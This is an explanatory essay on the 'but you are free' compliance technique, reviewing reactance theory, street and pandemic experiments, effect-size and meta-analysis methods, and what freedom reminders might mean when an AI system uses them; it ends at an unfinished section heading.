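# "But you are free to refuse": reactance theory, compliance experiments and freedom language in AI persuasion

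## The phrase, the experiments that test it and how results are measured

The "but you are free" (BYAF) technique adds to a request a statement that the other person is free to accept or refuse. For example, a stranger in a shopping mall asks a passer-by for coins to take the bus, then says, "But you are free to accept or to refuse." Psychologists who study requests report that people who hear this sentence agree more often than people who hear the request alone, even though both groups are free to refuse.

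The claim dates from 2000, when the French psychologists Guéguen and Pascual reported in *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance* that adding "but you are free to refuse" to a request for bus fare raised agreement from 10% to 47.5%. They noted that people often end requests with phrases such as "up to you to choose", but that nobody had directly tested the effect of these phrases. Other researchers have since tried different wordings and favours. In *Free to Say No* (2017), experimenters asked people to fill in a survey or lend a stranger their mobile phone, and added "feel free to say no" to half of the requests.

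Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, define BYAF as a technique to increase compliance, which makes the result part of the definition. Defining it by its wording alone is cleaner because it leaves open whether the technique works.

"Freedom reminder" is a wider term for any wording, from a person or a machine, that tells someone the choice is theirs. A chatbot that recommends a savings plan and closes with "the decision is entirely yours" is using one. Some readers will take that line as a courtesy and others as a sales device. Their disagreement depends on whether the reminder raises the share of people who do what the speaker asks and, if it does, whether that is a reason to trust or distrust the reminder when an AI system uses it.

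### How a compliance experiment works

Guéguen and Pascual had four helpers in their early twenties, two men and two women, ask people for bus money at a mall on sunny spring days. Each helper counted off a fixed number of pedestrians, then approached the next person who was alone and looked between 30 and 50. Forty people heard only the control request: "Sorry Madam/Sir, would you have some coins to take the bus, please?" Another forty heard the same request, in the same tone, followed by a reminder that they were free to refuse. If the person agreed, the helper waited for the money, estimated the amount, gave it back and explained the experiment.

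The share of people who agree to the plain request is the baseline. Some people hand over coins to anyone who asks, so the reminder's effect is the difference between the two groups' rates of agreement.

Experimenters must randomly assign people to hear the request with or without the reminder that they are free to refuse. If the helpers could choose, they might save the reminder for people with kind faces, and it would then look effective even if it had no effect. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in kindness, hurry and how much loose change they carry, but the groups will never match perfectly in any one study. With forty people in each group, one group can still have noticeably more generous people by chance.

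Random assignment does not fix some weaknesses in the design. A helper who speaks the reminder knows which version he is delivering, and he may smile more or stand differently without meaning to. The reminder also makes the request longer. Guéguen and Pascual assumed that the effect came from the meaning of the added words, not from the extra length. Testing that assumption requires a third group that hears an equally long sentence about something else.

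### Compliance, persuasion and felt freedom

The helpers in the mall counted compliance, which means doing what someone asks, whatever one thinks of it. Researchers also study persuasion, which is a change in what a person believes, values or intends, and felt freedom to refuse, which is how free people say they were to say no and how easy and comfortable they say it was or would have been. Experimenters observe compliance directly but normally have to ask people about persuasion and felt freedom.

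These outcomes don't always occur together in ordinary life. A man may lend his phone to a stranger while thinking it a bad idea, so he has complied without being persuaded. A woman may become convinced that a charity does good work and still give nothing. Someone who hands over a coin may do so gladly, or because refusing a polite young person face to face felt unbearable, and an observer can't tell which from the donation alone.

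A rise in compliance does not by itself show how free or pressured people felt. To explain their result, Guéguen and Pascual suggested that reminding people they can refuse may make them feel freer, and so commit more readily to what they do. They also suggested that the reminder may make people feel guilty if they refuse. People would feel less pressure under the first explanation and more under the second, but both predict the same increase in giving. Guéguen and Pascual measured neither feeling and called their interpretations premature.

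Asking people why they acted does not easily show how the phrase affects them. In *Does "chaining" always really work towards compliance gaining?*, researchers combined the "but you are free" (BYAF) technique with social proof (information that other people have already given) in appeals for charity. In one study, they also asked people why they had agreed or refused. The reasons were much the same in every condition, perhaps because the wording did not change how people thought about the request, or perhaps because people cannot report what influenced them. Donation counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

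For AI systems, this distinction matters more than the size of any effect. There is little to object to if a reminder raises compliance because people feel able to refuse and, on reflection, want to help, but if it works by making refusal more awkward, it has nearly the opposite effect to the one its wording implies.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose 20 of 100 people agree to the plain request and 30 of 100 agree when the reminder follows it. The difference is 10 percentage points. That figure is easy to understand and should come first in any report of a single experiment.

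Researchers often give an odds ratio instead. Odds compare the people who agreed with the people who did not. Without the reminder they are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and with it they are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The odds ratio divides the second figure by the first:

0.4286 / 0.25 = 1.71

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. If 30% of one group and 20% of the other agree, the odds ratio is 1.71, but people in the first group are only 1.5 times as likely to agree. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) warn in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewers of medical trials, that reading an odds ratio as "times as likely" is quite common in published work. This misreading exaggerates effects, most of all when the outcome is common.

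Researchers use the odds ratio, awkward as it is, partly because it expresses the same effect whether they count agreements or refusals. In the invented study, counting refusals instead of agreements changes the odds ratio from 1.71 to 1 / 1.71, or 0.58. "Times as likely" lacks that symmetry: people were 1.5 times as likely to agree and 0.875 times as likely to refuse, and you can't calculate one figure from the other without knowing the baseline.

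The same odds ratio corresponds to quite different practical effects at different baseline compliance rates. The figures below all assume an odds ratio of 1.71.

| Agree without the reminder | Agree with it | Gain in percentage points | Times as likely to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3% | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| 20% | 30% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 63.2% | 13.2 | 1.26 |
| 80% | 87.3% | 7.3 | 1.09 |

Some outcomes are scores rather than yes-or-no answers, such as people's ratings from 1 to 7 of how free they felt to refuse. Researchers compare these scores using a standardised difference such as Hedges' g. This is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers) pooled from both groups, with a small correction for small samples. If the averages are 4.5 and 5 and the pooled standard deviation is 1.5, g is about 0.33. Because g has no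 units, researchers can compare studies that used different scales.

To put a study of coins and a study of ratings on one scale, researchers convert between the two measures:

ln(odds ratio) = g × π/√3

Here ln is the natural logarithm and π/√3 is about 1.814. The formula assumes that each person has some degree of willingness and says yes if it passes a threshold. It also assumes that willingness follows a logistic distribution, a bell-like curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one, with the same spread in both groups. A reminder that works shifts the whole curve towards yes. The log of the odds ratio is the size of that shift in the curve's scale units, and one standard deviation is π/√3 of those units. Dividing by 1.814 therefore gives the shift in standard deviations, which is what g measures.

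For the invented study, ln(1.714) is 0.539, and 0.539 / 1.814 is 0.297, so compliance rates of 20% and 30% give a g of about 0.30. With 200 people, the small-sample correction is too small to change the second decimal. The conversion relies on an assumed distribution of willingness to give, which researchers can't observe. They see only whether a passer-by gives a coin.

A result also needs a confidence interval (CI), the range of effect sizes compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. If researchers repeated a study many times and worked out a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. For an odds ratio, the standard error of its logarithm (a measure of how far chance alone tends to move the result) is the square root of the sum of one over each of the four counts:

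√(1/20 + 1/80 + 1/30 + 1/70) = 0.33

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.539 and undoing the logarithm gives an interval from 0.89 to 3.29. In the invented study, ten more people in a hundred agreed with the reminder than without it, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight drop in the odds of agreement to a tripling. Because the interval includes 1, the study cannot rule out that the reminder has no effect, but it does not show that there is no effect. With ten times as many people and the same percentages, the interval would run from 1.40 to 2.11, which would remove most of the doubt about whether there is an effect.

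### Combining studies, and the ones that nobody published

Few compliance experiments include thousands of people, so researchers combine many small studies in a meta-analysis. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe two stages in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*. The analyst first expresses every study's result in the same measure, such as g, and then takes a weighted average. The usual weight is one over the square of the standard error, so precise studies count for more. The enlarged version of the invented study would get ten times the weight of the original.

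A fixed-effect analysis treats every study as an estimate of the same effect. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to differ from study to study and estimates the average. The random-effects analysis suits freedom reminders better, since there is no reason to expect them to raise compliance equally for a request for coins in the street and a request by e-mail.

Research on hotel towels is a good example of what pooling studies can do. The chapter *Meta-analysis* in the textbook *Experimentology* describes two studies by one team, in which hotel guests reused their towels more often when told that doing so was a social norm. The odds ratios were 1.46 and 1.35. Five later studies by other researchers found no statistically significant gain, and many people began to doubt the effect. In 2016, Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers combined the evidence and got an odds ratio of 1.26,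 with an interval from 1.07 to 1.46. The message seemed to work, though less well than the original two studies had suggested.

That average can be trusted only if the studies in it are a fair sample of the studies that people ran. Publication bias occurs when positive results are published more readily than null ones. To measure it, researchers have taken lists of clinical studies from ethics committees, conferences and regulators, and checked which ones were published in journals. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) reviews this work and reports that, on average, studies with positive results were more likely to be published, and published trials showed larger effects than unpublished ones. This evidence comes from health research. A street experiment on a few dozen passers-by probably leaves fewer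 records, which makes it harder to notice when one goes unpublished.

The inflation can arise without any dishonesty. Suppose a reminder raises agreement from 20% to 25%, and many teams test it with 100 people in each group. A team that sees 20 agreements in its control group needs at least 33 in the other group to reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance. That is a gain of 13 points, more than twice the true effect. If journals publish only statistically significant results, nearly every published estimate will be too large, and so will their average. Adding more such studies makes the problem worse in one respect, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

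Selective publication can greatly inflate an average effect. In the examples in a paper on meta-analysis that the economist Maximilian Kasy co-wrote, the average effect after correction for it was between 12% and 21% of the simple average. Those examples came from fields such as labour and development economics, so the percentages don't show how much to shrink the figures for BYAF. Fillon and colleagues' pooled g for the technique does fall from 0.44 to 0.11, with an interval that includes zero, when they keep only the seven studies whose design they rated least likely to distort the result.

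Analysts look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which charts each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, results from small studies should scatter widely and evenly around those from large ones. If small studies with weak effects are missing from the plot, some may have gone unpublished. Page and colleagues caution that the gap could also arise because small studies use weaker methods, or because the effect really is larger in the settings where they take place. It is safer to pool only studies that reviewers could identify before anyone knew the results, such as those registered in advance. There are often few of these, and when they are also small, the interval around the pooled estimate is wide.

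## Reactance theory and its tests, 1966 to 2021

More than thirty years before Guéguen and Pascual's bus-fare experiment, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory that gives a reason why reminding people of their freedom could change what they do. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), he assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things, and that when something threatens or removes one of those freedoms, they often want it back. He called this motivation reactance. Researchers testing the theory mostly studied opinions, choices and health advice rather than favours for strangers, but it still gives fairly exact predictions about when a freedom reminder should raise compliance and when it should have no effect.

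### From threat to restoration

Suppose a woman has kept Saturday morning free, and her neighbour tells her she has to help him move a sofa. In Brehm's terms, he threatens her freedom, this arouses reactance, and she tries to get the freedom back.

She has a freedom in this sense only if she knows she could spend the morning some other way and feels able to do so. People who never believed they had a freedom cannot feel reactance when someone takes it away (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019, *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*). The freedom can also be a freedom to feel something or hold an opinion.

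A threat is anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise. An outright ban eliminates the freedom, while an attempt to influence someone usually only threatens it. Kindness can also be a threat. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on the theory, gives the example of a favour that the recipient feels pressure to return.

The woman can restore her freedom directly by refusing to move the sofa. Psychologists call it a boomerang effect when people respond to pressure by doing or believing the opposite of what someone urged. Rosenberg and colleagues mention college students who drank more after a rise in the legal drinking age from 18 to 21 made them underage. If the woman can't refuse, she may recover some sense of freedom indirectly. She may think worse of her neighbour, enjoy watching a friend turn him down, tell herself that he never really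 pressed her, or find the lost morning more attractive than before. If none of this helps, reactance can give way to a feeling that she has no control.

Brehm expected more reactance when the freedom matters more to the person, when more freedoms are at stake and when the threat is larger. The evidence is best for the size of the threat, with severe threats arousing more reactance than mild ones. People also resist more when they can see that someone means to persuade them. Bessarabova's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure* (2010), describes a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which people warned of a persuasive appeal were less persuaded than people who were not. Researchers have studied the number of freedoms at stake much less. Rosenberg and colleagues find one experiment from 1970 that supports Brehm's prediction, one from 1975 that does not, and little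 since.

Some people may be quicker to feel reactance than others. In a 2024 experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message that presented COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory aroused more reactance than one that presented it as voluntary, but only among people who scored high on a questionnaire about their general tendency to feel reactance. Psychologists disagree about what such questionnaires measure. In a 2006 article, Brehm and Anca Miron suggested that the questionnaires might measure little more than people's general mood.

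### Two notes from a stranger

An early experiment shows both how well the theory can predict results and how hard it is to test. *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968) tested whether a threat to several freedoms arouses more reactance than a threat to one. Sensenig and Brehm recruited 99 women from psychology classes at Duke University and tested them in pairs. Each woman first marked on a 31-point scale how far she agreed with statements such as "Federal aid to church-run schools should be discontinued."

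The experimenter then told the pair that they would write short essays on five of these issues. One woman would decide which side both had to argue, and she could ask for the other's preference first. The women drew slips of paper to find out who would decide, but each woman's slip named the other person. The experimenter supplied the notes that each woman thought came from her partner.

Every note assigned the woman the side she already favoured. One version read "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you", and the other read "I've decided we will both agree with this." (The notes said "disagree" for women who disagreed with the statement.) Some of the women who got the blunt note expected the other person to choose their side for only the first essay, and the rest expected her to choose it for all five. The women rated their opinion again before they wrote anything. Sensenig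 and Brehm dropped nine women, mostly because their first ratings were at an end of the scale, which left 30 in each group.

| Note | Essays the other person would decide | Average change of opinion | Women who moved away from their own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| "if it's all right with you" | All five | +1.37 | 30% |
| "I've decided" | The first only | −0.27 | 43% |
| "I've decided" | All five | −4.17 | 63% |

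A positive number means that a woman became surer of her original side. The women who expected five decisions from a stranger privately moved away from a view they already held, with no reason to think the stranger would ever know. The gap between them and the women who got the polite note is 5.54 points, a large effect (Hedges' g of about 0.88). Both groups had identical instructions up to the note, and the experimenter tossed a coin at the last moment to choose which one each woman got. The women found the sender about equally likable and competent whichever note they got, so dislike is an unlikely explanation.

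But the blunt note had no reliable effect when it concerned a single essay. The 1.64-point difference between that group and the women who got the polite note could easily be due to chance. Two years earlier, Sensenig and Brehm had also tested whether the number of freedoms threatened mattered, using choices between pictures. People avoided the option that a stranger's note told them to pick, but expecting further notes did not make them avoid it more.

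"If it's all right with you" is close to a freedom reminder, so the experiment resembles the later bus-fare study. But the two notes also differ in that one states a preference and the other a decision, so nobody can tell how much of the 5.54 points came from the polite ending.

Later experimenters found even larger reversals. In a 1992 study that Bessarabova describes, women read the profiles of two men and chose one as a possible date. With no advice, 56% chose the man labelled A. When the experimenter mentioned that she liked him, 86% did. When the experimenter instead said "I don't see that there is any choice but to choose A", only 14% did. Bessarabova warns that a choice between two options makes such reversals easy to find, because anyone who wants to resist has to pick the other man. On a rating scale, the same person could rate him slightly lower.

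### How reactance came to be measured

These experimenters inferred reactance when people moved away from what someone had pressed on them, rather than measuring it. Brehm and Sharon Brehm wrote in 1981 that this was unavoidable because researchers could not measure reactance directly. As a result, according to Reynolds-Tylus, researchers too often blamed reactance when a persuasive message failed, without any evidence that the audience had felt it.

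James Dillard and Lijiang Shen disagreed with the Brehms and, in 2005, published two experiments that measured reactance by self-report. One used messages about flossing and the other messages about binge drinking by students. The forceful versions told people that they had to floss and that not flossing was stupid, or that they must drink responsibly and that no other conclusion was possible. Participants then rated from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel. They also wrote down whatever they had in mind as they read. Assistants divided these notes into single thoughts, removed expressions of feeling and anything irrelevant, and counted the negative thoughts that remained.

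Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of how reactance connects a threatening message to a changed attitude. In the first, reactance is only counterarguing, and in the second, it is only anger. In the third, it is both, and each affects attitudes separately. In the fourth, which they called the intertwined model, anger and counterarguments are so mixed that researchers should treat them as signs of a single state. The intertwined model fitted the data best for both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally to it.

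Stephen Rains and Monique Turner later added a fifth model, in which anger comes first and produces the counterarguments, and the intertwined model again did better. In 2013 Rains combined 20 studies with 4,942 participants in a meta-analysis, *The Nature of Psychological Reactance Revisited*, and reached the same conclusion. These results are a good deal of evidence for the intertwined model over its competitors, but weaker evidence that the questionnaires measure reactance in Brehm's sense, since all the competing models used the same components.

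Kim, Levine and Allen found that personal insults and poor arguments also produce the intertwined anger and negative thoughts that Dillard and Shen use to measure reactance. A follow-up, *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang*, repeated the result on a topic where messages could push people in the opposite direction from the one intended. So a person who scores high on the measure may have felt her freedom was under threat, or may just have thought the message was rude or stupid.

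Researchers therefore also ask people whether they felt a threat, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", and check whether that feeling explains their anger. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested this two-step sequence in a study of advice with 955 people and found that it fitted the data better than the logical alternatives.

The measures also let researchers estimate how strongly threatening language is linked to reactance, and reactance to persuasion. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) reports a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies. Threatening language had a correlation of 0.20 with reactance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. This is equivalent to a g of about 0.4 if the groups are equal in size. Anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion, and negative thoughts −0.18. Forceful wording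 annoys people, and annoyed people are somewhat harder to persuade, but neither link is strong.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), another meta-analysis, covers 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Its results were also broadly in line with the theory, though they varied a great deal between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on an analysis with the same numbers of studies and participants, adds that messages with more threatening features did not provoke a more intense reaction. This counts somewhat against the idea that reactance grows with the size of the threat, although counting features is a crude way to measure size.

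### Controlling language and "the choice is yours"

Most experiments on persuasive messages compare controlling language, such as "must", "ought" and "should", with softer wording, such as "perhaps" and "maybe". In an often-cited 1991 study, Bensley and Wu found that students drank more after a forceful message against drinking than after a mild one.

If people who read a forceful message agree with its advice less than people who read a mild one, the forceful message may have reduced their agreement, or it may only have been less persuasive. To tell which, researchers need to compare the forceful message's readers with a third group that reads no message.

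In *Psychological Reactance and Promotional Health Messages* (2007), Claude Miller and colleagues tested whether a closing line could reduce reactance to messages in favour of regular exercise. Controlling language made readers angrier and increased the threat they felt to their freedom. Some messages ended with a short "restoration postscript" suggesting that the decision was the reader's own, and this reduced the threat people felt after a forceful message. Miller and colleagues hoped that such a line could prevent boomerang effects. They also pointed out that it could disguise a message's persuasive purpose, which is an ethical problem with freedom reminders.

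Bessarabova noticed that earlier researchers had not tested whether the postscript changed anyone's attitude. In her experiment, people read a forceful or a mild message about recycling, followed by either a restoration postscript or a filler postscript. The filler controlled for the added length, which the bus-fare experiment had not done. The forceful message produced a boomerang effect, moving attitudes and intentions away from recycling. Bessarabova found that the restoration postscript might do harm after a mild message. She also measured some people's attitudes after a delay of one or two minutes, and her results suggest that reactance may not last.

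The journal article *Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure*, which reports on 143 people and uses the same topic as the dissertation and a similar design, shows the pattern more clearly. The postscript worked only after forceful messages, which fits Brehm's theory well because a mild message takes away little freedom and so leaves little to restore. The article and the dissertation are too closely related to count as independent confirmations.

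Other results fit less well with the idea that freedom reminders work by reducing reactance. Reynolds-Tylus, Smith and Moore showed 598 students a message encouraging them to step in when they see someone in trouble. Some students read a freedom reminder before the message, some after it, and some read none. Both reminders raised students' intention to act, but neither reduced their reactance. The increase in intention appeared only among women, in an analysis the researchers had not planned, so it may not be reliable.

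Bernard's *Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process* tested messages about exercise and nutrition on 396 participants. Forceful language made people feel threatened and aroused reactance, as expected, but it also produced more positive attitudes than gentler language did. Perhaps forceful wording makes a message sound more important or more certain, and that can outweigh the annoyance.

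Giving people a real choice may be more reliable than adding a postscript that tells them they have one, since the postscript doesn't change what they can do. In a 1975 experiment that Bessarabova describes, Heilman and Garner asked people to taste vinegar, offering some a bonus for each tasting and threatening others with a penalty if they refused. Compliance was lowest among people who faced the penalty and had no say in which vinegar they tasted. When people who faced the penalty could choose, even though only between vinegars, they complied as often as people who had both a choice and a bonus.

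### Commands during the pandemic

Nearly all these studies measured attitudes and intentions shortly after people read a message. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test whether commands also change behavior over the following days. The British prime minister announced the March 2020 lockdown with the words "You must stay at home!" Krpan and Dolan's *You Must Stay at Home!* (2021) tested whether such language could backfire.

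Krpan and Dolan's first study found little, so they ran two more with a wider set of reactance measures. The last included 1,969 people in the UK in autumn 2020. Everyone read six pieces of official advice, such as washing hands often and keeping two metres apart, and picked the one they could most improve on. One group read nothing more. Another read that they absolutely must follow the chosen advice for the next two days, under every circumstance. The remaining group read a request to do their best, a reminder that they were not obliged to, and a question about whether they intended to follow the advice. On the third day, the researchers asked everyone what they had done.

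| Average rating | Advice only | Command | Request with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt threat to autonomy (1 to 7) | 2.85 | 4.51 | 2.91 |
| Anger at the message (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 3.51 | 2.34 |
| Intention to follow the chosen advice (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 5.74 | 6.38 |
| How often they reported following it (0 to 4) | 1.87 | 1.83 | 2.04 |

The command clearly made people feel threatened and angry. It also left their intentions 0.64 points weaker (g of about 0.2) than the request with the reminder did. When Krpan and Dolan took felt threat and anger at the message into account, the gap disappeared, as reactance theory predicts.

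Compared with the advice alone, however, the command raised intentions, although Krpan and Dolan had expected it to lower them. They suggest that the command did arouse reactance, but that an explicit instruction to change also prompted people to act, and that this second effect was larger. Earlier researchers could not have seen this because they had mostly compared commands with gentler messages, without including a group that got no instruction.

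People who got the request with the reminder said they had followed the advice slightly more often than people who got the command, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Krpan and Dolan corrected for multiple comparisons. Combining this study with their first one, they put the difference at 0.02 points on the five-point scale, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.39. They found no evidence that commands made people behave worse, but the interval is wide enough to include a modest effect, and they relied on self-reported behaviour.

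In the preceding study of 1,719 people, the moderator that stood out was whether people thought their choices could affect society. Among those who did, the command and the plain advice differed less in how threatening they felt. That makes sense if people think a restriction is fairer when other people's lives depend on it.

The pandemic study is at best suggestive evidence about freedom reminders. The gentle message differed from the command in its reminder, its politeness and its question about intentions. Asking people what they intend to do may by itself strengthen that intention. No group received the same request without the reminder, so the study cannot isolate the reminder's effect.

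### What the theory predicts for a freedom reminder

If reactance explains why a freedom reminder works, the reminder removes some of the resistance that the request created, without adding a reason to say yes.

Let W be a person's willingness to do a favour when the request poses no threat. Let R be the amount by which reactance reduces that willingness, and let k, between 0 and 1, be the share of R that the reminder restores.

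Willingness without the reminder = W − R

Willingness with the reminder = W − (1 − k) × R

Gain from the reminder = k × R

If the request poses no threat, R is zero and the reminder has no effect. A larger threat makes R larger, so the same reminder raises willingness more. Because k can't exceed 1, the reminder can never raise willingness above W, so a pushy request with a reminder should do no better than a request that wasn't pushy.

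The pooled correlations give a rough idea of how large the gain could be. If threatening language reduces persuasion only by making people angry, its effect is the correlation between threatening language and anger (0.21) times the correlation between anger and persuasion (−0.23), or about −0.05. This corresponds to a g of about 0.10. A reminder that removed all the extra reactance caused by forceful wording would then raise compliance from 20% to about 23%. This assumes that behavior shifts as much as attitudes and intentions, which is optimistic given the pandemic results.

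Guéguen and Pascual's jump from 10% to 47.5% corresponds to a g of about 1.16, more than ten times as large. Reactance alone could explain it only if a polite request for bus money aroused far more resistance than a typical forceful health message. That is possible, since a stranger standing in front of you is harder to ignore than a paragraph on a screen, and even mild messages may arouse some reactance that the pooled figures leave out, but it is a lot to assume without measuring it. Either reactance to face-to-face requests is unusually strong, something other than reactance contributed, or the result was partly luck.

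Reactance theory predicts that a freedom reminder will do nothing for a gentle request. It would count against the theory as an explanation of these reminders if they helped gentle requests as much as pushy ones, or if a pushy request with a reminder got more compliance than a gentle request without one. It would also count against the theory if compliance rose while people felt just as threatened and annoyed as before, which is roughly what Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues found for intentions.

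Some researchers hold that every attempt to persuade threatens freedom a little, so a supporter of reactance theory can always explain contrary results by saying that even a gentle request must have been threatening. To rule that out, experimenters would have to ask people who hear only the plain request how threatening it felt. If almost everyone says "not at all" and adding the reminder that people are free to refuse still raises compliance, the cause is probably not reactance.

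## Experiments on the phrase and explanations of it, from 2000

In the mall, 4 of the 40 people who heard the plain request gave bus money, compared with 19 of the 40 who were also told they were free to accept or refuse. Guéguen and Pascual report that people who gave without the reminder gave an average of 3.25 francs (about 48 US cents at the time), while those who gave after hearing it averaged 7.05 francs ($1.04), slightly more than the bus fare of 6.80 francs.

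The odds ratio and g follow from the four counts:

Odds without the reminder = 4 / 36 = 0.111

Odds with the reminder = 19 / 21 = 0.905

Odds ratio = 0.905 / 0.111 = 8.1

g = ln(8.1) / 1.814 = about 1.2

The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.4 to 27. At the low end, the reminder would raise giving from 10% to about 21%, and at the high end to about 75%. Most of that uncertainty comes from how few people in the control group gave. If two more had given, the odds ratio would have been 5.1.

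The helpers knew which script they were using and also judged whether a person had agreed and how much the gift was worth, so their expectations could have affected both how they asked and what they recorded. Guéguen and Pascual found no differences between the four helpers, but each helper approached only about 20 people, so only a very large difference would have shown up.

The comparison of gift sizes is weaker than the comparison of how many people gave. Random assignment can make the two groups of 40 similar, but the 4 and the 19 who chose to give may still differ. The reminder may have brought in people who always give a full fare if they give anything. Comparing the totals from everyone approached avoids this problem. These were 13 francs without the reminder and about 134 francs with it.

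Fifteen years later, Pascual took part in a near repeat. In *Operationalizations of the “but you are free” technique with the word liberty* (2015), Pascual, Meineri and colleagues had three young men ask 320 people in the hall of a French train station for change for the bus, in almost the same words. Without the reminder 20.6% agreed, and with it 29.4% did, which gives an odds ratio of 1.6 (interval 0.96 to 2.7) and a g of about 0.26. The effect may be smaller than in the mall because, as Pascual and colleagues suggest, travellers with a train to catch are less attentive. But the sample was also four times larger, and large effects from small first studies often shrink when researchers collect more data.

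### Cigarettes, pancakes and a live spider

By 2002, Guéguen, Pascual and others had extended the reminder from street requests to computer-mediated ones. In 2013, Guéguen, Joule and colleagues published more than a dozen experiments that made the technique look very general. *You will probably refuse, but…* (Guéguen, 2016) summarises the range of favours: people gave money, smokers gave cigarettes, passers-by answered surveys and homeowners bought pancakes.

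The exact wording did not seem to matter much. "Do not feel obliged" and "do as you wish" also raised compliance, although neither contains the word "free", so the effect is less likely to depend on a quirk of one French sentence. Askers also got more agreement when they gave a freedom reminder twice than once, whether they repeated the same phrase or used two different ones.

These favours were easy to grant. In *The Effect of the "Evoking Freedom" Technique*, Guéguen, Silone and colleagues (2015) tested whether the reminder also works when the favour is unpleasant. A young man stopped 120 passers-by aged about 20 to 25 in the street and showed each of them a live trap-door spider in a sealed, see-through box. He asked them to look after it for him while he collected a parcel from the post office. Of those who heard the plain request, 36.7% agreed, compared with 53.3% of those also told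 that they were free to accept or refuse.

From the spider experiment, Guéguen and colleagues concluded that the technique is robust even when a request frightens people. If the two groups were equal in size, 32 of 60 people agreed to the request when reminded that they could refuse, compared with 22 of 60 without the reminder, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio just includes 1. The experiment is therefore weak evidence by itself but decent evidence when combined with other studies.

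| Request | Agreed without the reminder | Agreed with it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus fare in a mall, 2000 | 10% | 47.5% | 8.1 (2.4 to 27) |
| Bus fare in a train station, 2015 | 20.6% | 29.4% | 1.6 (0.96 to 2.7) |
| Money towards a wedding dress, 2015 | 38.9% | 54.4% | 1.9 (1.04 to 3.4) |
| Holding a spider, 2015 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 2.0 (0.95 to 4.1) |

The wedding-dress request comes from the other experiment by Pascual, Meineri and colleagues. The three 2015 results are close to each other and far from the 2000 result. An odds ratio of about 2 would still be useful to a charity, since it would raise the number of donors from 20 in a hundred to 33.

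Researchers have also tested the phrase in commerce. In *The Effect of the Evoking Freedom Technique on Compliance With a Server's Suggestion*, a waitress recommended a dish to restaurant patrons and told half of them they were free to choose. Such a recommendation is closer to ordinary advice than a request for coins is, because the patron is going to order something anyway.

### What each explanation predicts

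Guéguen and Pascual offered four explanations in 2000. They did not include reactance, although they cited Brehm for the idea that people comply much less when they feel they have lost a freedom. Researchers later added reactance, politeness and reciprocity as explanations.

Commitment was the explanation closest to the French group's tradition. In Charles Kiesler's 1971 theory, commitment is the bond between a person and an act, and it is stronger when the person feels that she chose the act freely. The French psychologists Joule and Beauvois built on this in their work on "compliance without pressure", meaning techniques that get people to do what someone wants while feeling that they are acting freely. One is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which the asker requests a small favour and then a larger one. Joule and Beauvois thought there was "nothing easier than creating a context of freedom",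 since the asker only has to say that the other person is free.

Kiesler's theory deals mostly with what happens after people act, such as whether they defend the act or go on to do similar things. It explains the foot-in-the-door technique well, because the small favour comes first and commits the person to the larger one. But a passer-by who is reminded that she is free to refuse hasn't done anything yet. To explain why she gives, the theory needs an extra assumption, which may well be true, that people are more likely to begin an act if it would feel like their own choice.

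Another explanation from 2000 is closely related to commitment. The reminder that you are free to refuse keeps you from attributing your gift to pressure, so you attribute it to your own kindness, and people who see themselves as kind tend to give.

In politeness theory, from the linguists Brown and Levinson, any request imposes on people, and a considerate speaker softens the imposition. Reminding people that they can refuse may simply make the asker sound considerate. In the reciprocity explanation, the asker gives people permission to refuse. People generally feel they should return what others give them, and a passer-by can only do so on the spot by agreeing to the request.

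In two of the explanations, guilt and social responsibility, the reminder adds a burden. Guilt makes refusing more unpleasant, perhaps because the person can no longer blame her refusal on the asker's pushiness. Social responsibility is the norm that people should help those who need it, and the reminder may make a person feel more involved in the asker's problem.

| Explanation | What the reminder changes | What else should happen if this is right |
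|---|---|---|
| Reduced reactance | The request feels less like a threat | People report less threat, and the reminder helps most when the request is pushy |
| Commitment | Giving feels more like one's own choice | People report feeling freer, and givers give more or keep helping afterwards |
| Politeness | The asker sounds more considerate | Any equally polite wording works as well |
| Reciprocity | The asker seems to have conceded something | The reminder works only if it comes from the asker and concerns this request |
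| Guilt | Refusing feels worse | People who refuse report feeling worse than those who refuse a plain request |
| Social responsibility | The asker's need feels more like one's own business | The reminder works for appeals for help but not for sales |

Measuring donations cannot show which of these six explanations is correct. But the social-responsibility account does not easily explain why homeowners bought pancakes, unless they thought of the purchase as a favour.

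### A word on a T-shirt

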